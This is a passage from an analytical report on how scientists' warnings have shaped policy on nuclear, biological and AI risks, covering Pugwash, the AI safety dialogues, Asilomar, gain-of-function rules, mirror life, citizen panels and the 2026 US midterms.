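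The panel could settle some scientific questions, but it will have more trouble influencing the countries that own nuclear weapons. Some of them opposed the study. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* takes this as proof that they want to hide how destructive their weapons are, though they may have expected the panel to take sides. One of its deputy chairs, Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, made that suspicion more plausible. He hoped to influence nuclear states by showing that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to a report on the first meeting in The Nation Thailand's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025). A scientific study ought to examine whether it would. Governments that distrust the panel will find a cautious report much harder to dismiss.

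### What the successes have in common

| Episode | Access to decision-makers | Did leaders already lean that way? | Measurements | Probable influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franck report and Szilard petition, 1945 | Poor | No | None | None on the use of the bomb |
| Civilian control, 1946 | Good, through Congress and the press | Some did | None | Considerable |
| Baby tooth survey, 1963 | Good, through Kennedy's adviser and the Senate | Yes | Strontium-90 in teeth | Modest, as part of a wider campaign |
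| Pugwash and the ABM Treaty, 1972 | Good, through Soviet scientists | Yes, they wanted an agreement | None | Possibly decisive |
| Nuclear winter, 1980s | Good in Moscow | Gorbachev did | Computer models only | Uncertain |

Scientists had access to sympathetic leaders in every case where they seem to have had some influence, but measurements played a part only in the test ban. Measurements probably matter most when scientists need public support, because a parent can understand why radioactive teeth are a danger without knowing a theory of nuclear strategy. Soviet leaders didn't need public support to agree to the ABM Treaty.

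Scientists' efforts can be very worthwhile even if they persuade only leaders who already lean towards a policy, who might not otherwise adopt it. For example, raising a treaty's chance of happening from 50% to 70% is a bigger contribution than raising a much less popular treaty's chance from 1% to 5%, unless the second treaty would be at least five times as valuable.

Rani studied Pugwash to find out how much Track II diplomacy can achieve at its best, so a typical series of conferences is likely to achieve less.

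### The Pugwash method applied to AI

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) use much of the same method. The prominent scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin from China and Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell from the West started them in October 2023. Senior researchers meet for a few days, discuss the dangers of AI and sign a joint statement. There have been five dialogues, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

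| Dialogue | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | International coordination on advanced AI |
| Beijing, 2024 | Red lines that AI development shouldn't cross |
| Venice, 2024 | Emergency agreements, safety guarantees and research on verification |
| Shanghai, 2025 | Red lines and research on AI that is safe by design |
| London, 2026 | Joint action against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

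The participants have some access to governments. IDAIS's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) describes how they presented their statement to a group of policymakers in Venice. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who took part in the Shanghai dialogue, also discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials in 2025.

In 2026 President Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control" of AI, which is close to what the dialogues had been recommending. But MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which quotes the speech, traces China's interest in international AI governance to at least 2017, six years before the first dialogue. Other Chinese scientists were also advising the leadership. No independent study of the dialogues' effects seems to exist, and nobody has publicly traced a government decision to them. Their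 firm results so far are five statements and a network of scientists.

The network may matter more than the statements, since most of the persuasion at Pugwash happened in private meetings. The organisers seem to understand this, and took a delegation to Tsinghua in March 2026. But AI scientists already read each other's papers and meet at ordinary conferences, so the dialogues add less contact than Pugwash did in 1957. Many participants are also already worried about AI when they arrive. To repeat what happened in 1964, the organisers would need to invite respected sceptics whom their leaders trust.

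The political opening also looks narrower, at least in Washington. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a 2026 meeting to which the United States sent a working-level official, who emphasised adoption and economic growth. An AI treaty would also be harder to verify. Satellites could spot a missile defence site, but a company can train a dangerous AI system in a data centre that looks like any other. The Venice proposal for research on verification is therefore one of the most useful things the dialogues have produced, because governments could use the results if they later wanted a treaty.

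The London statement also warned that within a year, attackers with very little technical skill would gain some of the hacking abilities that only states have had. If the organisers specify which abilities they mean, outsiders can check this forecast in mid-2027.

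## Biologists and the control of dangerous research

Biologists who fear an experiment can decline to do it, whereas physicists who feared the atomic bomb had to persuade governments, because only governments could build one. A few public agencies also fund much of biologists' research and can attach conditions to their grants without a new law, which makes it easier to turn a biologist's warning into a rule. But the people who judge the danger are often colleagues of those who want to do the work, or the officials who fund it.

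### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists in California learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria. Nobody knew whether such bacteria could harm people if they escaped. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) recounts how the researchers responded. After a conference in 1973, a letter on behalf of a number of them asked the US science academies to study the danger. In 1974 Paul Berg, whose laboratory had done some of the earliest experiments, led a second letter asking colleagues to postpone certain experiments until an international conference could discuss them. As far as anyone can tell, they all did. Berg later acknowledged that no data showed a health risk, though none ruled one out.

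About 150 molecular biologists met for three days in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference, on the California coast. They agreed that the precautions for each experiment should match its estimated risk, and that some experiments should wait. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on their recommendations. Institutions had to follow the guidelines to receive NIH funding.

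This is unusually clear evidence of the scientists' influence. They raised the problem and wrote the recommendations, and an agency adopted most of them within about sixteen months. Officials had shown little sign of acting on their own, and few would have understood the technique without the scientists' help.

Critics objected to how the scientists had defined the problem. The conference left biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda. Sundaram counts a handful of lawyers, one bioethicist and a few journalists besides the biologists, and the journalists were under an effective embargo. According to Inf'OGM (2025), the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained in the same year that nobody had explicitly considered the broader social and ethical implications. The historian Charles Weiner wrote that the conference dealt with "the means, not the ends" (quoted in GMWatch, 2025).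 Sundaram also suggests that the scientists may have acted so visibly to avoid stricter regulation. Congress considered several bills on the subject in the late 1970s and passed none.

Leaving out biological warfare looks worse in hindsight, because the Soviet Union was then building a secret weapons programme that would use the new genetics. But the narrow agenda probably allowed 150 people to agree in three days. If they had also tried to settle the ethics of altering human genes, they might not have produced any safety rules.

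The accidents that people feared didn't happen, and NIH began relaxing the guidelines before the end of the decade. Most biologists now think the original danger was small, which would make the warning largely a false alarm. But it did little to hold back research, since the voluntary pause lasted about seven months and the rules that followed let most of the work resume. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, says that people who use insulin, now made by engineered microbes, should be grateful for Asilomar as well as for genetic engineering.

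The guidelines have lasted for fifty years, with many revisions. In August 2026 NIH proposed to replace them with a policy that would also cover natural pathogens and toxins. Under the draft, a senior official at each institution would have to give a written assurance of compliance, which NIH would approve for four years at a time (NIH 2026, list of changes). The public had no chance to comment before Asilomar, but this time, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the agency held six regional listening sessions before writing the draft and then took public comments until 19 October.

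### Back to Asilomar

About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference. The agenda was far wider than in 1975. The Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* lists AI, pathogen research, biological weapons and the release of engineered organisms among the subjects. The organisers also invited social scientists, artists, journalists and campaigners.

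GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports an open statement that challenged the democratic legitimacy of any policy proposals from the meeting. GMWatch also published an account by a participant who thought that most of the people there effectively worked in biotechnology. GMWatch campaigns against genetically modified food, so it was likely to be critical, but an invitation-only conference can't claim to represent the public.

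The meeting produced 27 statements, which the organisers called "entreaties". Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes them as a reference for scholars, policymakers and the public. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* says that at least 30 participants had to sign each one. That is about a tenth of those present, so the organisers could publish a statement that most participants disliked. In 1975 governments received one set of recommendations about one technique, and NIH could put them into effect. The 2025 meeting took on the broader questions that critics had wanted the 1975 meeting to discuss, but it gave governments much less to adopt. The next day, however, the Hoover Institution and the OECD ran a workshop that brought some of the same ideas to a group of 50 scholars, government representatives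 and industry leaders (Hoover Institution, 2025).

### Making pathogens more dangerous

The self-restraint of 1974 has been much harder to repeat in virology. In 2011 two teams with US government funding wrote papers on altering a lethal bird flu virus in ways that might let it spread between people. The teams wanted to learn how a pandemic might begin. Other scientists worried that there might be an accident or that someone might use the papers as instructions.

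The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of outside experts, whether journals should publish the papers. The board first recommended leaving out some details. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that officials called the members back in early 2012 to consider revised drafts. By then, publishing with details removed was no longer an option, and the board voted to publish both papers in full. Francis Collins, the head of NIH, and Anthony Fauci, whose office had funded the research, were among those who argued for publication.

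One member, Michael Imperiale, found the public health argument compelling, and the board may well have been right. But the agency that had paid for the work also helped make the case to the board for publishing it. The board was deciding very late, when the experiments were finished and it could affect only who read about them. Later policies are meant to ensure that such work is reviewed before it begins.

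| Date | Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Publish both flu papers in full | The advisory board, at the government's request |
| October 2014 | Pause new federal funding for some flu and coronavirus studies | The Obama administration |
| 2017 | End the pause and send risky proposals to a special review | The federal government |
| May 2024 | Extend special review to more studies | The Biden White House |
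| May 2025 | Suspend funding until a new policy is ready | President Trump, by executive order |
| July 2026 | Prohibit federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research | The Trump administration |

The 2014 pause followed a campaign and a series of accidents. That year the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and a colleague used records of laboratory infections to argue that these experiments could start a pandemic. The virologist Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the flu studies, replied that the work had already shown why countries should keep stocks of bird flu vaccine. Other virologists said Lipsitch had misread the infection data.

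Estimates of the risk depend heavily on their assumptions. Suppose, using invented figures, that each laboratory has a 1 in 500 chance per year of infecting a worker with an enhanced virus, and that one such infection in ten starts a pandemic. Ten laboratories working for ten years would then have about a 2% chance of causing one (100 × 1/500 × 1/10). If the chance of infection were 1 in 5,000 instead, the chance of a pandemic would be about 0.2%. Laboratories haven't done enough of this work for anyone to measure the true infection rate, so both sides had to use figures from other kinds of research.

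In June 2014 dozens of staff at a government laboratory may have been exposed to anthrax. On 1 July somebody found old vials of smallpox virus in an unsecured NIH storeroom, and news soon broke that another government laboratory had accidentally shipped a dangerous flu virus. The advisory board's longest-serving members also received emails dismissing them. That month Lipsitch and about 20 others met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and called for a careful comparison of risks and benefits. Hundreds of scientists signed their statement, and hundreds signed a rival one expressing confidence in existing safety standards.

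The government announced the pause in October. Arturo Casadevall, one of the dismissed board members, told Undark that a "huge luck element" had helped the Cambridge group get attention. Scientists had been giving similar warnings since the flu papers, so the accidents probably explain the timing. The campaign probably affected what the government did, because laboratory accidents alone would have been a reason for better locks and inventories. The Cambridge group gave officials a specific category of research to examine, and the government used the pause to assess the risks and benefits of that research.

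### What the controls cost

Some of the controls disrupted harmless work. Undark interviewed several virologists after officials paused their projects, some of which were on ordinary seasonal flu. At the University of Pittsburgh, biosafety officers brought the police to Seema Lakdawala's laboratory to confiscate viruses that the university later accepted weren't dangerous.

The review that replaced the pause could also be very slow. In February 2022, one team asked NIH to fund a study of mutations in a weakened Covid-19 virus. A secret committee rejected the proposal in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. The researcher described the case anonymously, and the committee may have had other reasons. Even so, researchers need an answer within months, and a committee that can end a project by delaying it doesn't have to explain why the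 project is dangerous.

Covid-19 turned a dispute among scientists into a partisan one. A laboratory in Wuhan had used some US money for coronavirus research, and many experts accept that the pandemic might have begun with an accident there, though nobody has shown that it did. In 2022 the advisory board drafted tighter rules that would cover viruses with low fatality rates if they spread easily enough (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022). The board sent its final proposals to the government in March 2023. In May 2024 the White House issued a new policy that put more studies under special review. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that the policy was narrower than a proposal from the year before.

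### The ban of 2026

The 2024 policy had barely had time to take effect when, in May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) names seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. Federal agencies may not fund research that seeks one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences". A new review body will consider borderline proposals, normally within 90 days. Agencies also may not fund biological research in countries that the government lists as of concern.

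In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of this research. How much it prohibits is unclear. For example, a study of how seasonal flu becomes resistant to a drug would involve one of the seven outcomes, and whether it was allowed would depend on what the reviewers counted as a significant consequence. Even Lipsitch, who had campaigned for stricter controls for more than a decade, said the policy's effects could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology thinks the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. One of its officers said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign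 collaboration* that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead.

The policy gave agencies until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to form their own committees. The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies have finished, so a late start by the review body would prolong it. The new body should be less secretive than the old committee, because it has to name its members and publish a yearly report. But the funding agencies set it up and still make the final decision on each grant.

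The biggest gap is private research. A company that takes no federal money can ignore the policy, though it might lose the chance of a grant later. According to the policy, stopping all such work in the United States would require a new law. Purely computational work is mostly exempt too, even when it is used to design new pathogens, and the White House will set up a group to monitor it. That had been the advisory board's latest task. NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* lists only five voting members out of a possible 25 and no meeting since November 2024, so the board apparently had no part in the ban.

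Scientists' warnings did shape the result. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that the prohibited outcomes mostly come from a list that a committee of scientists drew up in 2004. But politicians decided to ban the research, rather than review it more carefully, after a pandemic that many of them blamed on a laboratory. In 2014, the Cambridge group had considered calling for a moratorium but settled on requesting risk assessments.

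### Mirror life

The newest warning was about mirror bacteria, which are also the danger behind one of the issues in the 2026 conservation scan. Nobody has yet made these bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect mirror bacteria.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that researchers might be able to build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years, and argued that nobody should build them. The group included two Nobel laureates, and some members had spent years working towards the technology, according to an article by members of the group in Think Global Health. The warning is more believable because these scientists were giving up a goal of their own. In slides presented at the National Academies, the group argued that no containment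 could prevent deliberate misuse. Some antibiotics might work, but doctors couldn't give them to wild animals, plants and whole ecosystems.

Not everybody accepted the analysis. Dr Perrin, an immunologist, told AAI (2025), the news service of the American Association of Immunologists, that it should have covered more fully how the immune system might respond and the many drugs that might help. Researchers have no mirror bacteria to test, so they can study only parts of the question, such as how immune cells react to mirror proteins.

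The authors then organised meetings to examine their conclusions, and the Institut Pasteur, the University of Manchester and others held talks on the subject. Several American funders said they wouldn't pay for attempts to create mirror life, according to *Danger in the mirror* in The Biologist. The US National Academies held a workshop and published its proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing and that laboratories had already built several of its basic parts, according to BBC Science Focus.

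Accounts differ on whether anyone is still trying to create mirror bacteria. Those who issued the warning told *The Biologist* that they didn't believe anyone was actively pursuing them, but WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) states that scientists have begun early work towards creating them. The accounts may differ because the same research can serve more than one purpose. Mirror proteins can last longer in the body than ordinary ones, which could make them useful as drugs, and a laboratory that learns to make them in quantity has also solved part of the problem of building a mirror cell.

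Biologists therefore agree much more about the final step than about where research should stop before it. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’* describes a survey of professionals in which 27% wanted to prohibit research explicitly aimed at creating mirror organisms, 31% opposed a prohibition and 42% were unsure. Yet 80% thought governments should already be considering regulation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, and regulating the enabling technologies later.

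The US government acted sooner than that. A footnote to its July 2026 policy, nineteen months after the warning, lists the creation of mirror organisms among the prohibited outcomes. Wain-Hobson welcomed this as in line with what many of the *Science* authors wanted. The evidence that the warning influenced the policy is good by the standards historians apply to nuclear scientists. Hardly anyone outside the field had heard of mirror organisms before December 2024, and officials probably wouldn't have added them to a policy on pathogens without the warning. This looks like instrumental use, although the officials haven't published their reasons.

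The ban was also easy to adopt. Few people had grants to lose in what *Biological risk from the mirror world* described as a minor subfield without much money, and NTI's *Risky Business* sees no practical benefit in mirror organisms themselves. In virology, by contrast, hundreds of scientists had signed a statement defending their field. The ban covers only federal funding and does not restrict most of the enabling research, so its effect on the risk depends on whether other governments and private funders follow.

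### A commission with seats in Congress

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) had an easier route to legislation than any group of scientists. Congress set it up in 2022, and its members include sitting senators and representatives as well as outside experts. In its final report, in April 2025, the commission warned that China was catching up in biotechnology and called for at least $15 billion of investment over five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*.

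As of 1 August 2026, NSCEB (2026) counted 26 provisions in law that reflected its recommendations "either in full or in part", and 40 recommendations on which either house had taken bipartisan action. The 26 provisions may not amount to 26 adopted recommendations, because Congress can split one recommendation into several provisions or enact only part of it. Some of the commission's ideas became law before its final report. NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces FY25 NDAA Biotechnology Provisions* (2024) describes a group of them in the defence act of December 2024.

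Still, this is a far better legislative record than most advisory bodies have. The commission drafts bills itself, and its members can introduce them. National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that three commissioners were among the sponsors of two bills in September 2026 to protect biological data and infrastructure. The commission has also made good use of the yearly defence act, which Congress almost always passes. But legislators who cared enough about biotechnology to join the commission might have sponsored similar bills anyway.

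Most of what the commission achieved has little to do with preventing a catastrophe. The defence act for 2026 followed its advice by creating an office to manage military biotechnology and requiring a strategy for it, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The act was likely to do little to speed up the commercial use of military research, according to BioCentury's *Defense bill's China, biotech research provisions likely to have limited impact* (2025). A bill that bears directly on the risk of an engineered pandemic, by making DNA suppliers screen their customers and orders, reached the Senate in January 2026, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The commission lists it among the bills that reflect its recommendations, but by August it had not become law. Congress seems to act more quickly on competition with China than on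 biosecurity.

The commission is also temporary. Its original mandate was to end in October 2026, 18 months after its final report. Somebody else will have to check whether agencies carry out the laws. Two House Republicans began to do this in September by asking NIH and two other agencies whether they had implemented the commission's recommendations, according to National Law Review's *House Bill Seeks Information on Federal Biotechnology Research and Security* (2026).

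### Scientific advice under two weapons treaties

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons allow a rough comparison of arms control with and without a standing scientific board. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires the head of its organisation in The Hague to set up a scientific advisory board. Its 25 independent experts meet regularly and form temporary groups on particular subjects. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar, and had no such board for its first fifty years. Its members have mostly reviewed new science at conferences about five years apart and at occasional meetings of experts. Diplomats could discuss a danger at these meetings, but nobody had the job of giving them joint advice.

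The clearest sign that the chemical board mattered is its advice on drugs that act on the brain. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. The treaty lets police use riot control agents such as tear gas, and some governments wanted to ensure that nobody could claim this exception for drugs that act on the brain. The board advised that these drugs didn't fit the treaty's definition of a riot control agent. In 2021 the members decided, over Russia's objections, that using them as aerosols for law enforcement was inconsistent with the treaty. The advice removed a technical argument against the decision, but the decision came nineteen years after the siege, and several governments had pushed for it throughout that time.

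The board did much worse on Novichoks, a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed in secret. Although a Russian chemist had described them publicly in the 1990s, the board reported in 2013 that it had too little information to comment on whether they existed. Expert advisers can't assess a weapon if the governments that know about it won't tell them. Governments added Novichoks to the treaty's control lists in 2019, after somebody used one to poison a former spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England.

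The chemical treaty also works better for reasons other than its board. It has inspectors and hundreds of staff, and its members can outvote an objector, while the biological treaty has no inspectors, only a handful of staff, and members who decide by consensus. A scientific board for the biological treaty would not change that, but it could have given governments a shared account of mirror life, which the treaty already forbids as a weapon but not as an experiment. WHO and the UN's own advisory board took up the subject instead.

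In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to work towards a permanent way of reviewing new science. They disagreed about whether to use a small group of experts, which would be faster, or to include every government, which would have more legitimacy. Some developing countries also wanted a parallel scheme for sharing biotechnology. In December 2024 negotiators came close to a deal on both the reviews and the sharing scheme but couldn't reach consensus. Their mandate runs until the next review conference, due by the end of 2027. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, since NIH estimates that the American biosecurity board needs about $190,000 a year, including staff.

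## Public deliberation and public pressure

The physicists and biologists who changed policy mostly worked through officials and funding agencies, though the baby tooth survey also involved thousands of families. In *Watching the doomsday clock together*, Martin Rees (2017), an astronomer who co-founded a centre for the study of existential risk in Cambridge, argues that scientists should appeal to the public more often. He thinks politicians concentrate on what is urgent, local and likely to affect their re-election, and that they notice issues that make headlines and fill their in-boxes. A warning about 2050 does neither, so scientists may have more influence if they campaign and let voters and journalists amplify the message.

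Rees's examples are mixed. In *The World in 2050 and Beyond*, he credits direct talks between scientists and members of Parliament with producing Britain's widely admired law on embryos and stem cells. The public debate about genetically modified crops, by contrast, came too late, when campaigners and companies had taken sides. His best example of public influence is the Pope's 2015 letter on climate change, for which two scientists had laid the groundwork. He also wants Britain to copy JASON, a group of academics who spend about six weeks together each summer advising the US government, so he isn't asking scientists to give up private advice. Writing after Covid-19, Rees made an exception for emergencies, when scientists do have direct influence.

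One difficulty with this argument is that Rees also thinks people worry too much about small risks, such as plane crashes and carcinogens in food, and too little about new threats that could be devastating. If he is right, politicians who respond to the messages in their in-boxes will work on the wrong dangers. A campaign therefore has to change what people worry about, which is harder than intensifying the worries they already have.

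### Citizens who question experts

One way to involve the public is to give a few people time to learn about a subject first. The Danish Board of Technology held its first consensus conference in 1987, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. The method has five steps:

1. The board chooses about 14 volunteers with no special knowledge of the subject and a mix of ages, jobs and home regions.
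2. The panel spends two weekends learning the basics, writing its questions and helping to choose the experts.
3. At a public conference lasting three or four days, the experts answer the questions and the panel cross-examines them.
4. The panel writes a report that all its members can accept. The experts may correct factual errors but can't change the conclusions.
5. The panel presents the report to an audience that includes journalists and politicians, and the board sends it to parliament.

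After the first conference, the Danish parliament left the genetic engineering of animals out of a national research programme, as the panel had wanted. After a conference on the human genome in 1989, it restricted the use of genetic tests by employers and insurers. But Denmark had passed one of the world's first laws on gene technology in 1986, so its politicians were already cautious before any panel met. Simon Joss surveyed and interviewed members of parliament for a study published in 1998. He found that the conferences were well known and had informed debate, but rarely affected legislation directly. Their use was therefore mostly conceptual, though this finding relies on politicians' memories.

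The Danish Board of Technology worked for parliament, so its citizen panels had legislators to report to. In 1997 a group in Boston held the first American consensus conference, on telecommunications, but no legislature was waiting for its conclusions. David Guston's evaluation found that the participants learned a good deal but that policy hardly changed.

Timing also explains much of what happened to more recent panels. In early 2024, Belgium's government brought together 60 randomly selected citizens for three weekends to discuss AI in Europe. They finished in April, a month after the European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act. In 2022, a British citizens' jury of people with experience of genetic conditions met to discuss editing the genes of human embryos. Most members wanted the government to consider allowing the technique for serious diseases. Three years later, the British Parliament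 had not changed the law.

Taiwan has the best documented success. In March 2024 its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and selected about 450 people to discuss scam advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. They met online in small groups and supported making platforms verify their advertisers' identities. In July the legislature passed a law that requires this. The ministry was already working on the problem and fraud was a major political issue, so the assembly probably contributed to the law rather than causing it. Scams are also unusually urgent and local for a technological danger. Nobody seems to have shown that a citizens' assembly changed a government's policy on an existential risk.

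### Public attention and Congress

Most people never join an assembly, but politicians can see what they post online. Schiff collected 4.9 million public Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, along with messages about AI from members of Congress and articles in the New York Times. He sorted them by subject and tested whether members of Congress posted more about AI in weeks when the public did, accounting for trends in each series.

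The table shows how many more messages Congress posted when public messages rose by one standard deviation, a typical week-to-week swing. The p-value is the chance of finding a link at least that strong if there were none.

| Subject | Congress's weekly average | Additional messages | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22% | 0.003 |
| Innovation and the economy | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20% | 0.015 |
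| Ethics and social effects | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13% | 0.149 |
| International competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 4% | 0.733 |

In the other direction, a similar rise in Congress's messages was associated with only 2.4% more messages from the public, which makes it less likely that the public was simply following Congress. But both may have been reacting to the same news, and Schiff warns against treating the results as proof of causation. He also cites an earlier study of 100 policy topics in which the general public did not lead Congress's priorities.

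Schiff concludes that the public had no special role in drawing Congress's attention to the ethics of AI. That is fair, but the figures don't show that the public had less influence on ethics than on innovation. The p-values imply that the gap between 0.46 and 0.26 messages is smaller than its margin of error, so it could easily be due to chance.

The share of Congress's messages about AI that discussed ethics rose from almost zero to around half, while the share of public messages that did so rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Something other than the people posting with #AI must have caused most of the change in Congress's messages, and academics and campaign groups are plausible candidates. The people who posted with #AI in 2018 were also an unusual group that probably included many enthusiasts and marketers, and members of Congress can tweet more about an issue without passing a law on it.

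### What warnings do to public opinion

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which a total of 10,800 people read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about its present harms or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, so warnings can change opinion at least briefly. They didn't make people less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which still concerned participants more than catastrophe did.

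Many Americans already want caution in AI development. In an October poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). In a September poll, half of voters said AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026). Eight in ten adults want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026).

But about as many people in the October poll wanted the government to protect workers, and majorities also called economic growth and the environment highly important. Politicians learn little from voters' support for all these goals unless those voters would vote against someone who failed to deliver them.

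### Public statements by AI scientists

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no leading company paused.

In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. It asked for nothing specific, which made it easy to endorse. Eight days after it appeared, the British government announced an international summit on AI safety, and in September the president of the European Commission quoted it to the European Parliament. But Britain had already promised £100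 million for an AI taskforce in April, and its prime minister had discussed existential risk with the heads of the same three companies six days before the statement appeared. The statement probably made extinction a more respectable subject for officials who were already interested.

In its October 2025 statement, the institute went much further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Don Beyer, a member of Congress, endorsed the statement, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. No major government has imposed such a ban.

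An individual researcher, Jacob Coxon, drew a faster reaction on 8 September 2026 by resigning from Anthropic and publicly accusing it and OpenAI, a previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026) counts at least 22 elected leaders, mostly Democrats, who responded within 24 hours with calls for legislation. Representative Ro Khanna wanted a federal agency and criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models. Rees would predict this response, since a private memo from Coxon would almost certainly not have drawn so many replies so quickly. The next day California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced that he was signing two AI bills. The state legislature must have passed them before the resignation, so Coxon could have affected the timing or publicity of the signing but not the bills' contents.

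### The American midterms of 2026

The elections of 3 November tested whether concern about AI turns into votes. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI didn't decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that a Republican polling firm found only 1% of respondents named AI as what drove their vote. Yet more than half of voters called AI data centres a major factor in the CBS News exit poll, according to *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026). The two results are compatible because voters could name many major factors, and about nine in ten also named corruption.

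Local votes were much clearer. Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 contests, and Mills quotes a Stanford law professor who saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that voted for restrictions. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from bans to zoning rules. The opposition was therefore less national than the total suggests.

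Some politicians acted before election day. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had welcomed data centres but froze new connections to the grid in August, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026). Public anger may have persuaded him, but requests for power had also passed five times the grid's record peak, which was a good reason on its own.

Politicians' beliefs about why they won or lost may matter more than the true reasons. In October Blair Levin, a former telecoms official, predicted that if Abbott lost and the Democrat Sherrod Brown won in Ohio, politicians would conclude that the revolt against AI was real, and both things happened. McHugh, Sutton and colleagues report in *Big Tech goes down with GOP* that Senator Jon Ossoff mentioned the risk of human extinction in his victory speech. They also quote a Republican consultant who considered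 the Iran war and its effects at home top factors for voters. If the consultant is right, Congress may pass AI laws partly because politicians misread the election.

Campaign money is weaker evidence. Hashim writes that groups favouring AI safety did very well and the industry's groups did badly. But *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both main networks had mostly stopped directly supporting candidates by the general election, and each could claim winners it had backed in the primaries.

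Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in the first few months of 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful AI models. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) is more cautious, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump could veto them. If Democrats hold 56 seats, as Hashim thought possible the morning after the election, they would need 4 Republican senators to pass a bill and 11 to override a veto. The cautious view seems better supported, though hearings are very likely because they need only a majority.

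Even a successful revolt against data centers may not reduce existential risk, because public pressure tends to produce remedies for what the public minds most. Voters complained about electricity bills, water and jobs, and they got limits on construction. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of planned American expansion, which might slow AI development somewhat. But companies can build elsewhere, and Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. Zoning rules also don't require companies to test models for dangerous abilities.

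### Who should decide which risks to take?

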